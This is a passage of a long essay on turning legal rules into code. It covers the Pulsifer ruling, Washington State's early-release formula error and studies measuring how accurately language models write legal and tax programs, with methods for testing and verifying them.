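- (A) more than 4 criminal history points, leaving out any points from 1-point offences;
- (B) a prior 3-point offence; and
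- (C) a prior 2-point violent offence.

A past sentence of more than 13 months normally earns three points, one of between 60 days and 13 months earns two, and a shorter one earns one. Pulsifer had two 3-point offences, so he had A and B but not C. He argued that the provision excluded only people who had all three. The government argued that any one of them was enough. Both positions are easy to write as code:

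```
# Pulsifer: only the combination excludes a defendant
relief = not (A and B and C)

# The government: each item excludes a defendant by itself
relief = (not A) and (not B) and (not C)
```

Three true-or-false facts give eight possible cases. "Relief" here means passing this condition; a defendant must still meet the other four.

| A | B | C | Pulsifer's reading | Government's reading | A record that fits |
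|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Relief | Relief | Two 1-point offences |
| Yes | No | No | Relief | No relief | Three non-violent 2-point offences |
| No | Yes | No | Relief | No relief | One 3-point offence |
| No | No | Yes | Relief | No relief | One violent 2-point offence |
| Yes | Yes | No | Relief | No relief | Two 3-point offences (Pulsifer) |
| Yes | No | Yes | Relief | No relief | Three 2-point offences, one of them violent |
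| No | Yes | Yes | Relief | No relief | Disputed |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No relief | No relief | One 3-point and one violent 2-point offence |

The two readings give different answers in six of the eight rows. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted the government's reading by six votes to three. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, accepted that the grammar allowed both readings. Someone warned not to drink and drive is being told not to do both together, whereas a patient told not to eat, drink and smoke before an operation must avoid all three. Readers know the difference because they know about cars and operations, so Kagan looked at what A, B and C contained.

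Kagan's main argument was that a 3-point offence and a 2-point offence add up to five points, which is more than four. If B and C together always produce A, the disputed row is impossible, and on Pulsifer's reading Congress could have deleted A without changing anyone's result. She thought it implausible that Congress had written a condition with no effect. Pulsifer's reading would also have favoured some worse records over better ones. A man with five violent 3-point offences could get relief because he had no 2-point offence, while a man with one 3-point and one violent 2-point offence could not.

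Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, denied that B and C always produce A. Suppose a man finished a two-year sentence 20 years ago and has a recent conviction for a violent 2-point offence. The old conviction is too old to add to his total, so he has only two points. Gorsuch would still call it a 3-point offence, because the guidelines assign three points to a sentence of that length before other rules exclude it. The man therefore has B and C without A, so A is not redundant. Kagan replied that an offence has three points only if it adds three to the total, so a conviction too old to count is a zero-point offence. On the majority's view, only seven of the eight combinations of A, B and C can occur, and the readings differ in five of them. On the dissent's view, all eight can occur, and the readings differ in six.

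The dispute over old convictions still matters to a programmer, even though the Court has adopted the government's reading. Consider a woman whose only previous conviction is 20 years old and carried a two-year prison sentence. Under the majority's definition, she has none of A, B or C, so she passes the test. But a programmer might well turn B into the question "Has the defendant ever received a sentence of more than 13 months?" The program would then deny her relief, even though it used "and", "or" and "not" correctly.

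Logical operators can also introduce errors. A programmer who copied the statute's "and" into the brackets would write `not (A and B and C)`, which is Pulsifer's reading, the one the Court rejected. The shortest correct version is `not (A or B or C)`. Because the statute's "and" becomes "or" in the code, a lawyer comparing the two word by word could easily report the correct line as a mistake.

An ordinary test case might not reveal the difference either. The man with the flat has two 1-point offences, which puts him in the top row, where both readings give relief. If one of his earlier sentences had been 14 months, he would have had a 3-point offence, and the choice of operator would have decided whether the ten-year minimum applied to him. According to a Sentencing Commission analysis that Gorsuch cited, about 66% of drug offenders would be eligible under Pulsifer's reading and about 44%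 under the government's.

Pulsifer's reading, which the Supreme Court rejected, was a reasonable one. Before the ruling, three federal appeal courts had adopted it and four had adopted the other. The government had conceded in earlier litigation that it was the most natural reading of the words. In a survey of ordinary Americans that Gorsuch also cited, the largest group of participants agreed with Pulsifer about a sentence built in the same way. Someone who formalised the provision in 2019 had to choose a logical operator with no ruling to follow, and either choice would have been wrong in part of the country.

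### Nine models, ten provisions

Judges who disagree about what "and" means in a law write opinions explaining why. When a language model translates the law into code, its choice of logical operator may go unnoticed, so it helps to be able to find the cases that depend on that choice. Vernie and Grabmair developed a method for doing this and used it to measure how often models disagree.

The study used ten provisions of EU law that each lead to a yes-or-no answer, on subjects including data protection, unfair contract terms and artificial intelligence. Nine models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each formalised every provision as a tree of conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 then matched the conditions that meant the same thing in different trees. For each pair of trees, a SAT solver listed the cases on which they disagreed. A SAT solver is a program that finds true and false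 values that satisfy a logical formula, or shows that none exist. Here the formula stated, in effect, that the two trees give opposite answers.

Vernie and Grabmair illustrate the method with an invented law. A hospital may keep a patient's records if it has a legal basis (*b*) and no ground for deletion applies. The law lists two grounds, that the retention period has expired (*p*) and that the patient has requested erasure (*e*), but has neither "and" nor "or" between them. One formalisation treats either ground as sufficient, and the other requires both:

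```
keep_1 = b and not (p or e)
keep_2 = b and not (p and e)
```

The solver finds that the formalisations disagree whenever *b* is true and exactly one of *p* and *e* is true. A language model then turns some of these patterns into short stories for a lawyer to judge. In one, the retention period expired last month, the patient has made no request, and the lawyer decides whether the hospital may keep the records. The lawyer can answer without reading any logic, and the answer shows which formalisation to correct.

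On the real provisions, 304 pairs of trees had enough in common for a useful comparison, and about half of these gave different answers on at least one case. Those pairs had anywhere from one pattern of disagreement to tens of thousands. Trees that shared more of their structure did not have noticeably fewer disagreements, so a reviewer can tell little from the similarity of two formalisations about whether they give the same answers.

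The figure of one half does not apply to every kind of law. Vernie and Grabmair deliberately picked provisions with nested conditions, and a model would have much less to decide with a table of drug weights. The models saw only the text of each provision, without the definitions, official guidance and case law that a lawyer would consult. Each model formalised each provision only once, so some of the disagreement may be chance variation that would also appear between two attempts by the same model. The researchers could check that the matching of conditions was consistent, but not that it was correct.

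Their most striking case comes from Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans systems that categorise people by their biometric data to infer race, political opinions and other sensitive characteristics. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Suppose a company sells police forces a system that infers people's race from their faces, and nobody uses it to label or filter lawfully acquired data. Four of the nine models produced formalisations that made the system illegal, because they applied the requirement of lawful acquisition to the police as well. Another four treated law enforcement as a separate exception, which made the system legal. The ninth model's tree had no branch for this distinction.

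European institutions and campaigners also disagree about this clause. Vernie and Grabmair report that the European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one illustration of a single exception, while civil-society groups favour a narrower reading. They don't take a side. An official who had asked only one of the eight models would have received a definite answer, possibly in tidy, well-labelled code, with no indication that four of the other seven gave a different one.

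Other disagreements came from plain mistakes. Under EU consumer law, a contract term can be unfair only if the parties did not negotiate it individually. A business that claims to have negotiated a standard term must prove it. The model Kimi K2.5 treated a term as non-negotiated only if the business had drafted it in advance *and* could not prove negotiation. So when a gym manager made up a clause on the spot that limited liability for injuries to €500, Kimi's formalisation did not count it as unfair, even though the customer had no say in it. Two other models joined the conditions with "or" and reached the opposite result, which Vernie and Grabmair consider correct.

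GLM-5.1, one of those two, nevertheless shared another mistake with Kimi. Both defined a non-negotiated term as one drafted in advance, although the law gives advance drafting as only one case. A SAT solver comparing their formalisations could not expose this error, because it looks for disagreement and both were wrong in the same way. Human institutions have the same difficulty when everyone works from the same faulty formula.

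### Washington's release dates

For 13 years, prisons in Washington State released people early because of a formula of this kind. No language model was involved. *Investigative Report* (Washington Governor's Office, 2016) gives the fullest account, based on interviews with 58 witnesses by two former federal prosecutors.

Most prisoners in Washington could earn up to a third off their basic sentence through good behaviour and approved activities. Some also had to serve an extra term in full, for using a weapon, for example. This was called an enhancement. The Department of Corrections counted time spent in county jail before sentencing toward the enhancement. As a result, one prisoner, King, lost the 57 days he had earned off his sentence while in jail. On 3 July 2002, the state's supreme court ruled that the department had to count jail time toward the basic sentence instead.

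Someone then had to turn the ruling into a formula. The investigators give the example of a man with a basic sentence of 1,490 days who has spent 138 days in jail and earned 69 days off there. The maximum reduction is a third of 1,490, or 496⅔ days. Correctly applied, the ruling leads to exactly that figure, but the department's program allowed more:

| Days | Correct formula | Department's formula |
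|---|---|---|
| Basic sentence | 1,490 | 1,490 |
| Subtract days served in jail | 138 | – |
| Subtract days off earned in jail | 69 | 69 |
| Remainder | 1,283 | 1,421 |
| A third of the remainder | 427⅔ | 473⅔ |
| Add the days off earned in jail | 69 | 69 |
| Total reduction | 496⅔ | 542⅔ |

The man would leave prison 46 days early. In general, the program allowed a reduction of *G* + (*S* − *G*)/3, where *S* is the basic sentence and *G* is the time off earned in jail, but the maximum was *S*/3. The excess is two-thirds of *G*, however long the sentence. A busy records clerk might not notice it on a sentence of 1,490 days, where it raises the total reduction from 33% to about 36%, but the same excess would be obvious on a sentence of a few months.

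The department probably installed the change by March 2003. In 2002 the state's lawyers had advised that staff would probably need to calculate sentences by hand until programmers updated the computers, according to *Internal review sheds light on role of AG in early release of prisoners* (Cornfield, 2016). But anyone who used the department's formula by hand got the same wrong answer. In 2007 Ronda Larson, an assistant attorney general, questioned why prisoners were getting this credit at all, but she did not realise that it took them over the legal maximum. A new computer system, OMNI, replaced the old one in August 2008 and had the same error.

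The parents of a stabbing victim found the fault in December 2012, when they worked out the attacker's release date themselves and saw that the official one was too early. The attacker, Curtis Robinson, was serving 18 months, including a 12-month enhancement. An email released by the Washington State Department of Corrections (2012) confirms that OMNI was taking 58% off his basic sentence instead of 33%. Staff recalculated by hand and moved his release from 5 February to 22 March 2013.

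Larson advised the department to correct Robinson's date and let everyone else wait for the software fix. She thought the error mattered only when the basic sentence was short, but it affected prisoners with enhancements whatever the length of their sentences, as the formula implies and as the records manager, Wendy Stigall, soon worked out from examples. On 27 December, Stigall asked for an urgent correction. Programmers and testers estimated it would take 36 hours of work. The Washington Governor's Office found that the information technology group then postponed the correction 16 times, mostly without recording a reason, and finished it on 12 January 2016.

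Staff could have managed the checks by hand in the meantime. Stigall had a list of 2,786 prisoners with enhanced or mandatory sentences, but only 103 were due for release in the first four months of 2013. A simple recalculation took five or ten minutes, although a complicated one could take hours. In the summer of 2013, because the legislature had changed the rules, staff even audited the time off that prisoners had earned in jail, but their six pages of instructions did not mention the known fault.

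The way the department classified software problems may not have helped. Its programmers called a problem a defect if the software failed to meet its requirements, and an enhancement if the software met them but the requirements were wrong. By that test the release dates were not a defect, because the program was correctly following a mistaken request made in 2002.

Governor Jay Inslee learned of the problem in December 2015 and announced it five days later. Officials first estimated that there had been up to 3,200 early releases. The investigators' figures suggest about 2,750, with roughly 1,620 before December 2011 and 1,137 afterwards. In the cases from the last four years, the average error was 59 days, according to the Washington State Department of Corrections. KNKX's *'Incompetence' And 'Inexplicable Failure' Led To Early Release Of Inmates* (2016) reports that two people died as a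 result of the early releases. The investigators blamed several officials and the legal advice, and found that neither Inslee nor the former corrections secretary had known. In their own report, state senate Republicans blamed both men for the delay, according to the Associated Press (2016).

Washington's sentencing law made further errors likely. A 2005 review, done while OMNI was still in development, traced half of the system's most serious defects to the complexity of sentencing (Northwest News Network, 2016). A year after the scandal, the interim corrections secretary expected more mistakes (Jenkins, 2016, *Corrections Secretary*).

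In 2018 staff found another fault. It affected people who had been released from prison to community supervision and sent back for breaking its conditions, as well as some who had started on supervision or in drug treatment. O'Sullivan and Brunner report in *Corrections agency discovers sentence calculation problem* that by early 2019 the department knew of two people it had released too early and ten it had held too long. Nearly 50 employees were checking up to 3,512 cases by hand. Sometimes they could not correct the release date in the database, so they typed the right date into the notes on the person's file.

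The earlier fault was discovered because a victim's family had a reason to check the release date and enough information to do so. Prisoners whose release date is too late have an even stronger reason to check, but they need to know how the department calculated it. Prisoners have no incentive to report an error in their favour, which may be why the department apparently received no complaints about the formula from 2003 to 2012.

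In July 2024, staff at the Washington State Department of Corrections were still checking supervision end dates by hand. The department's *OMNI Sentencing Calculation Module Project* (2024) calls the existing calculations "inflexible and outdated" and proposes a rules engine, a separate component for the legal rules that programmers can update more quickly. The department reported to the legislature on its implementation in *Report on DOC Sentence Calculation Module* (2025). Quicker updates would have shortened the three-year wait for a correction after 2012, but they would not have prevented the original error, because the formula the department requested only three weeks after the court's ruling was wrong.

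## How often AI-written legal programs give the right answer

Comparing the results of Washington's faulty formula with a few correctly calculated prison sentences would have exposed the error in 2002. Researchers now run this kind of check on code that language models write. They give a model the legal text, run the program it produces on cases with known answers, and count how many it gets right. Some also ask the same model to answer the cases directly, to see whether writing a program helps.

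Besides accuracy, the two uses differ in how many people a correction helps. A programmer who corrects an error in a program fixes it for everyone, but correcting one answer from a model that decides cases itself doesn't help the next person.

### The first experiments

Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes experiments that two Georgetown University groups ran in 2024 and early 2025 with GPT-4o, then a leading model. In one, the model filled in a template of food-stamp rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Relying only on its training, it got every income and asset limit wrong. When the researchers supplied extracts from the states' policy documents, it got nearly all the rules right.

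Writing code was harder. The researchers asked for a program to decide whether someone in Georgia must register for work to receive food stamps. They tried a bare request, a detailed one, and a sequence in which the model summarised the policy, drafted the logic in plain steps and then turned the steps into code. The detailed request worked best, but no version was fully correct. The program from the bare request used a person's school status without collecting it, and stopped with an error. The staged version left out some of the policy's conditions. Georgia exempts carers only if they look after certain people, such as a child under six, but the drafted steps exempted every carer.

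A faulty program is harder to spot if it runs without crashing. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) had the still older GPT-4 translate four legal statements into code. Three of the four translations ran and looked plausible but contained the wrong rule, and two of those three imposed a duty on the wrong people.

A larger test used rules that a government already runs. People in the Netherlands can check on an official website whether a project, such as building a wind turbine, needs a permit. The website uses decision models, linked tables of questions and outcomes that experts wrote from Dutch environment and planning law. In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to write its own versions of 95 of these models from the legal text. Graus could run 58 of GPT-5.1's versions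 and compare them with the official ones on 13,080 combinations of answers. Even when GPT-5.1 was told which questions to use and what kind of result to return, its versions gave the official answer only 51–53% of the time on average.

GPT-5.1 had five attempts at each of 58 legal programs. The best attempt matched the official version completely for 19 programs and on at least 90% of inputs for 29. But an agency can't pick the best of five attempts unless it already has a reliable test.

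These scores probably understate what the language model could do, because Graus switched off its step-by-step reasoning and gave it no chance to correct its work, and the scoring counted rare combinations of answers as heavily as common ones. The study's most useful finding for a reviewer is that a generated model's resemblance to the official version can be misleading. One generated model for wind-turbine noise had almost the same structure as the official version but gave the right answer on only 30% of inputs. Another for alarm systems used two decision steps instead of nine and was right every time.

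### Tax returns, answered and programmed

The strongest results come from American income tax. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, had language models turn 26 federal and state tax forms and their printed instructions into a program. Each form line that needs a calculation became its own small function, and the complete program ran to more than 10,000 lines of code. For comparison, they note that Direct File, the US tax agency's own free filing system, took over two years and $16 million to build.

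The test cases were tax returns that certified public accountants had written for a separate project, TaxCalcBench. The researchers kept these returns from the models while the models wrote and corrected their programs. A return counted as right only if every line was right.

A model produced the direct answers by filling in a return from a taxpayer's facts and the instructions, with or without searching the web. The researchers scored the programs first as the model wrote them in one pass, then after it had corrected them using practice returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free, human-written tax package. In general repair, the model received details of how the program had failed and could revise it freely. In line-by-line repair, the system found the lines of the return with wrong values and had the model rewrite only the functions for those lines.

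| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer with web search | Program, one pass | Program, general repair | Program, line-by-line repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | – | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | – | 27.5% | 75% | 75% |
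| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | – | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are the scores for tax year 2025, and a dash means the paper gives no result. GPT-6 did far better when it wrote a program than when it answered directly. With web search, it computed 89% of individual lines correctly, but only 66% of its returns were right, because one wrong line makes the whole return wrong. Under more lenient marking, 78% of its returns were right.

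The columns are not quite comparable, however. The paper describes a test set of 51 returns, but no whole number out of 51 comes to 38% or 95%. The direct scores fit a total of 50 returns and the program scores fit 40, which would mean GPT-6 got 33 of 50 right with web search and 38 of 40 with its first program. If the program tests left out ten difficult returns, the program scores are too high. But even if the first program and the repaired version had both failed all ten, the first would have scored 38 out of 50, or 76%, and the repaired version 80%, still well above the 66% GPT-6 scored with web search.

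Claude Opus 5.5 did no better by writing a program in one pass than by answering with web search. The program got 21 of 40 returns right. Even if it had been tested on ten more returns and got them all right, its score would have been 62%, just below the 64% the model reached with web search. Writing a program gave better results only once the model could run it, see the mistakes and correct them. Qwen, a much smaller model, never wrote a program that got a whole return right, although more than half of its lines were right.

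Repair did not always help. Han and colleagues repeated the test with three of the models on the 2024 forms, where the scores do fit 51 returns. GPT-6's one-pass program got all 51 right, but the version from general repair got only 44. After line-by-line repair, GPT-5.5 reached 95% on the 2025 forms but only 35% on the 2024 forms. Most of the incorrect 2024 returns were wrong because GPT-5.5 miscoded line 35a of the main federal form, which computes the refund. Every taxpayer who was due a refund got an incorrect return, even though 91% of all lines were right. An agency therefore has to test the program it intends to use rather than rely on the model's score on last year's forms.

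A program can get a perfect score and still contain mistakes. One that gets 7% of returns wrong has about a one-in-20 chance of getting 40 randomly chosen returns all right (0.93^40 ≈ 0.05). The returns also didn't test all of the code. The code splits into branches wherever a rule treats people differently, as with couples who file separately. The 2025 test returns used only 73% of these branches, so a mistake in the other 27% could not have lowered any score.

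The researchers compared 50 of the functions that Claude Opus 5.5 had written with reference versions across all possible inputs, to find mistakes that test returns might miss. They proved that 43 were equivalent. The other seven gave a different answer for at least some taxpayers, and in six of these the Opus function was wrong. Virginia, for example, allows an extra exemption for a spouse aged 65 or over. The Opus function looked for the spouse's date of birth under the label "SpouseDOB", but the label in the data ended with a colon, so the function never found the date and never counted an elderly spouse. In the seventh case the reference version was wrong, because it used $400,000 for some widowed taxpayers where the instructions said $200,000.

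### When the model decides each case

Direct answers score lower and can also change without warning. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested how well models follow exceptions to exceptions. Their company, Aethis, makes a system that applies rules with ordinary logic, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models fail.

One test used an invented law on spacecraft crews. Under this law, pilots need a licence and 500 flight hours. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless of age or mission. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 judged 61 of 68 cases correctly and wrongly rejected the other seven applicants. One was a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence, apparently rejected for being under 60, although the 1,000-hour exemption has no age limit. Repeating each of the seven cases ten times produced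 70 wrong answers, so taking the majority answer would not have helped. More explicit instructions about exemptions cut the wrongful rejections from seven to four, but the model then accepted 20 people who did not qualify.

Sentencing rules such as the safety valve have a similar structure.

In April the researchers repeated the test with the same instructions on models with the same names. Claude Opus 4.6 now got 67 of 68 cases right. That change is unlikely to be due to chance, given the 70 consecutive failures in March. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. On a set of insurance cases, GPT-5.4 went from 56 of 58 right to all 58. Nobody had announced a new version of any of these models. OpenAI had since withdrawn GPT-5.3, so nobody could repeat its results.

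Most of the changes were improvements, but they would still cause problems for an agency that used such a model to decide cases. The agency's accuracy test would have measured an earlier version of the model, and a court might be unable to reproduce a decision made before the changes. If the agency instead used a program the model had written, later changes to the model would not affect how the program runs.

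The Aethis system scored 100% throughout. This score is little evidence of how accurate AI-written programs are, because the correct answers came from the same rules the system was running, and its makers did not use a language model to write those rules. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their system guarantees only that it applies the rules as written, and that the rules may misstate the law. They also withdrew an earlier finding because they could not reproduce it.

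For sentencing itself, the main evidence is the study by Soni and colleagues, who tested GPT-5 on 200 federal cases from 2021 to 2025. For each case the model received a summary of the facts, 65 of them on average, and could consult the statutes and guidelines manual for the relevant year. It had to give the exact total offence level. The researchers tried four ways of giving it access to the law:

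| How GPT-5 consulted the law | Exact offence level | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| One search, then an answer | 7.5% | 2.87 levels |
| Several rounds of searching | 11% | 2.80 levels |
| Browsing the manuals section by section | 15.5% | 3.04 levels |
| A team of specialised agents | 14.5% | 2.34 levels |

The team of agents got no output for 35 cases because the wording of the criminal statutes triggered the provider's content filter. Leaving those cases out would raise the team's score to 18% at most.

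The researchers examined 25 of the failures from section-by-section browsing. In 16, the model took a wrong step, such as starting from the wrong guideline or combining several counts without checking the result. Another four calculations stopped early, and five left out something the manual required, such as a mandatory reduction.

GPT-5 did not write a program in any of these tests, so 15.5% does not measure the accuracy of AI-written sentencing software. The task also includes work that people would still do if they used a rule program, such as deciding from the evidence whether a flat counts as drug premises.

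The answer key is debatable too, because each correct answer was the offence level that one side had proposed in a memorandum to the judge. The researchers used the prosecution's memorandum where they could. Human reviewers checked that the documents supported the figure, but the judge may have settled on another. Suppose the prosecution's memorandum added two levels for drug premises and the defence disputed them. If GPT-5 left those levels out, its answer counted as wrong, even if the judge left them out too. Since many adjustments are worth two levels, a single dispute could account for much of an average error of two or three levels. The study doesn't show how often this happened.

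The sentencing study also used GPT-5, a model from 2025. In the tax study, the score for a program written in one pass rose from 17.5% with GPT-5.5 to 95% with GPT-6. The sentencing result is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, even when they answer directly.

### Who writes the answer key

Most studies grade legal programs against answers from people who have read the same law as the model. If a researcher and the model misunderstand a clause in the same way, the program's wrong answer is marked correct. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, measured how much difference this makes.

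The study concerns a Korean rule on which companies count as small or medium-sized, a status that brings tax and procurement benefits. Roughly speaking, a company must keep its average revenue over three years below a ceiling for its industry. Companies on the stock market state their status in their annual reports, which gave Bae 10,901 yearly records from 1,677 companies. Bae wrote one program by hand and had four language models write others, then compared the models' programs with both the handwritten one and the records. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the main model in the study, produced these results:

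| What the model had to work from | Agreement with Bae's program | Agreement with company records |
|---|---|---|
| No legal text | 93.9% | 86.6% |
| The main provisions in force at the time | 96.8% | 88.4% |
| Exactly the provisions needed | 98.9% | 89.0% |

The AI-written programs in the bottom row have almost perfect scores in the middle column because they reproduced Bae's reading of the law very closely, including in cases where it did not fit the records. Bae's own program agreed with the records only 89.1% of the time, so the middle column alone overstates how often the AI-written programs were right.

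The choice of answer key also affects how much the right legal text seems to help the model. Compared with no text, the exact provisions improved agreement with Bae's program by 5.0 points but agreement with the records by only 2.4. Some of this difference is expected, because Bae's program matches the records in only 89.1% of cases. When a model's program changes an answer to agree with Bae's, it therefore has an 89.1% chance of gaining a match with the records and a 10.9% chance of losing one. That is an expected net gain of about 0.78 matches per changed answer, so a gain of 5.0 points should shrink to 3.9. It shrank further, which suggests that the fuller text helped the model copy Bae's reading particularly in cases where the records disagreed with it. Bae chose this calculation after seeing some of the data and so treats the result as exploratory.

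Not all of the 11% of cases that don't match the records are program errors. Companies assess their own status and sometimes get it wrong. Bae's program also left out the rules on ownership by larger business groups, for lack of data. In a sample of 60 mismatches, about a third seemed to result from those missing rules, and just over a quarter from events before the records began. The programs' true error rate against the law is therefore unknown. The overall average also mostly reflects easier cases. Only 12% of the records concerned companies within 20% of their revenue ceiling, and even Bae's program matched just 77% of those.

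One short clause caused a surprising share of the errors. When Korea replaced its test in 2015, a clause found only in the closing notes of the amending decree let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. In the first year, programs written by Claude Opus 5.5 matched the records of companies the clause covered 93.5% of the time when the model had the clause, and 34.8% when it had only the main provisions.

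The clause is also ambiguous about what happens after 2018. A company that outgrows the ceiling normally keeps its status for another three years, but the clause could be read as taking this away from companies it has already protected. Bae assumed this reading and a practising lawyer agreed, but no court or ministry appears to have ruled on the point. The two readings give different answers for 189 records, of which 130 support Bae's reading and 59 support the other. Grading against either reading would mark some reasonable programs wrong.

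Bae also had to discard a round of results because the AI agents had worked in a folder that contained the project's files. Evaluation data files appeared in the logs of 33 of 78 runs. In that round, models given no legal text stated the correct revenue ceiling every time. When Bae repeated the exercise in isolated folders, the models stated it correctly in 60% of cases.

### From tax forms to sentencing

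None of these studies tested an AI-written sentencing program, so the tax results are the closest guide. Much of a guideline calculation, like a tax form, consists of adding, subtracting and looking up values in tables. The tax forms in the test contained chains of up to 30 dependent calculations, while the range for the man with the cocaine flat took five steps. The models that coded those forms correctly should be able to code the sentencing steps too.

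But Han and colleagues chose tax forms because officials had already done most of the interpretation by writing instructions for what ordinary taxpayers should enter on each line. Maryland's worksheet could serve the same purpose. The federal guidelines require more interpretation, and some answers depend on court rulings. Before *Pulsifer*, no set of test cases could have shown which reading of the safety valve the Supreme Court would adopt. The models that Vernie and Grabmair tested often disagreed when they had to interpret EU provisions themselves.

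Repair also requires practice cases that give the correct value for each step. The tax returns showed the correct value on every line, so the system could find the function that had failed. The sentencing cases of Soni and colleagues give only a final offence level. If a program gives 32 and the answer key gives 30, the mistake could be in the drug quantity, the premises or the safety valve. A sentencing commission would need to write cases with settled facts and an agreed value for each step, including unusual cases such as those involving old convictions or offences under earlier versions of the guidelines.

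A sentencing program would need to be tested on many cases, because one that passed 40 could still have an error rate of 7%, just as a tax program could. At that rate, it would give the wrong sentencing range for more than 4,300 of the 61,678 people whom federal judges sentenced in fiscal year 2024.

An agency replacing an old calculator has thousands of past results and might use them to check the new program's answers. In Washington, a program that correctly coded the court's ruling would have failed that test, while one that copied the department's formula would have passed.

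## Testing and proving AI-written programs

An agency that can't trust its old calculator's results needs other ways to check a new program. These checks work the same way whether a person or a language model wrote the code. They differ from one another in how much of the law someone has to state correctly beforehand and in which errors they miss.

### Cases with known answers

The simplest check is to run the program on a set of facts for which the correct answer is known, then compare the program's answer with the correct one. A pass establishes only that the program is right for those facts.

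Testing is enough for one part of a sentencing calculation, the lookup in the federal sentencing table, because a tester can try every cell. The table has 43 offence levels and six criminal history categories, which makes 258 cells. The tester can copy the 258 ranges from the manual, and a computer can compare them with the program's in less than a second. The tester should also try totals that are off the table, because the guidelines treat any total above 43 as 43, and a program that looks for a 44th row may crash.

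The steps before the table have far more combinations. Suppose the offence level depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the defendant had a gun or led other people. Those facts can combine in 1,048,576 ways. A computer can run that many cases in minutes, but somebody has to know the right answer to each. A lawyer who spent five minutes on every case would need almost 50 years of full-time work. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any source of correct answers. Drug weights, financial losses and dates multiply the possibilities further.

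Testers therefore have to choose their cases, and the most useful are often right at a threshold. In the federal fraud table that took effect in November 2026, a loss of more than $150,000 adds eight levels. A test with a loss of exactly $150,000 would catch a program that adds them for "$150,000 or more", while tests at $149,000 and $151,000 would miss the error.

The writer of the program should not see all of the test cases. If a language model can see a case, it can adjust the code until that case passes without correcting the rule behind the error. A held-out test, which the tester keeps from the program's writer, shows how the code handles facts it was not fitted to. But each held-out test works only once. If the program fails and the tester gives the model the details for a repair, that case becomes an ordinary example and the agency needs a new one. The agency also has to store held-out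 cases where the model cannot open them. Bae had to discard a round of results on Korean company rules because the AI agents could reach the project's files.

### Relations between cases

A tester can find some errors without knowing the correct answer to any case. If two defendants differ only in that one has an extra conviction, that defendant's guideline range should not be lower than the other's. A computer can generate a million such pairs, and because the law guarantees the relation, any pair that breaks it is strong evidence of an error. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that the program is correct, because a program that gave every defendant the same range would also pass.

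Both readings of the safety valve in *Pulsifer* pass this test, because under either one an extra conviction can make a defendant ineligible for relief but never eligible. The test therefore can't show which reading is correct. Pulsifer's reading would fail a stricter relation, that replacing a conviction with a more serious one should never help the defendant. But that relation was part of the majority's argument, so a tester who adopted it before the ruling would have been taking the government's side.

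The most detailed trial of such tests on AI-written legal code concerns American income tax. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes Synedrion, a team of language-model agents. One agent turns an official tax publication into a structured list of rules, and others write and review the code. A testing agent then devises relations, runs the program on related taxpayer cases and reports failures for the coding agents to fix.

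Simple relations compare two people. A blind taxpayer, for example, should owe no more than an otherwise identical sighted taxpayer, and someone with a higher income should owe at least as much tax. The second relation misses a serious error in one of the paper's examples. A single person pays 10% on the first $11,600 of income and 12% on the next part, so the tax on $20,000 is $2,168. A faulty program that charges a flat 12% gives $2,400, but it passes because it still charges more to people who earn more.

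To catch this, Synedrion also compares how fast the tax rises. Suppose the rate goes up from 12% to 22% at $40,525, and the testing agent tries incomes of $35,000, $40,525 and $48,000. Between the first two, the tax should rise by 12 cents for each extra dollar. Between the lowest and the highest, it should rise by an average of about 18 cents, because part of the extra income is taxed at 22%. A flat-rate program gives the same figure both times and fails. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues call these comparisons higher-order relations.

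The hardest of their six tasks was to calculate tax on retirement payments, including the penalties for taking money out early. They generated ten programs with each set-up and ran them on test cases drawn from a program that they had written by hand. The table gives the share of cases that the worst of the ten programs passed:

| Model | Agents without relational tests | With simple relations | With higher-order relations |
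|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 55% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 83% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 86% | 93% |

When the same models wrote the code alone, their worst programs passed at most 15% of the cases, so most of the gain came from dividing up the work. The tests then improved the results for every model. All three models date from 2024, and current ones would presumably start from a higher level. On the hardest task, the extra testing raised the amount of text that the agents processed from about 111,000 tokens, or fragments of words, to 450,000. "Correct" here means agreement with the researchers' own program, which they acknowledge may contain mistakes.

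A relation can also be wrong, as with the rule that higher income never means lower tax. One of the six tasks included the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers that at first grows as they earn more, so someone who earns an extra $1,000 may owe less tax overall or receive a larger refund. A correct program would break the rule, and a model that "repaired" the program to satisfy it would introduce an error. Somebody has to check each relation against the law before relying on it.

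### A proof for every case

Formal verification tries to prove that a program meets its specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. A successful proof covers every permitted input, not just a sample of test cases. If the proof fails, the verification software can often supply a case in which the program violates the specification.

Washington State's limit on time off, a third of the basic sentence, makes a short example. Let *S* be the basic sentence, *J* the days already served in county jail, and *G* the days earned off there, at most one for every two served. The limit then needs only two lines:

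```
for all S, J, G  where  0 <= 2*G <= J  and  J + G <= S:
    reduction(S, J, G) <= S/3
```

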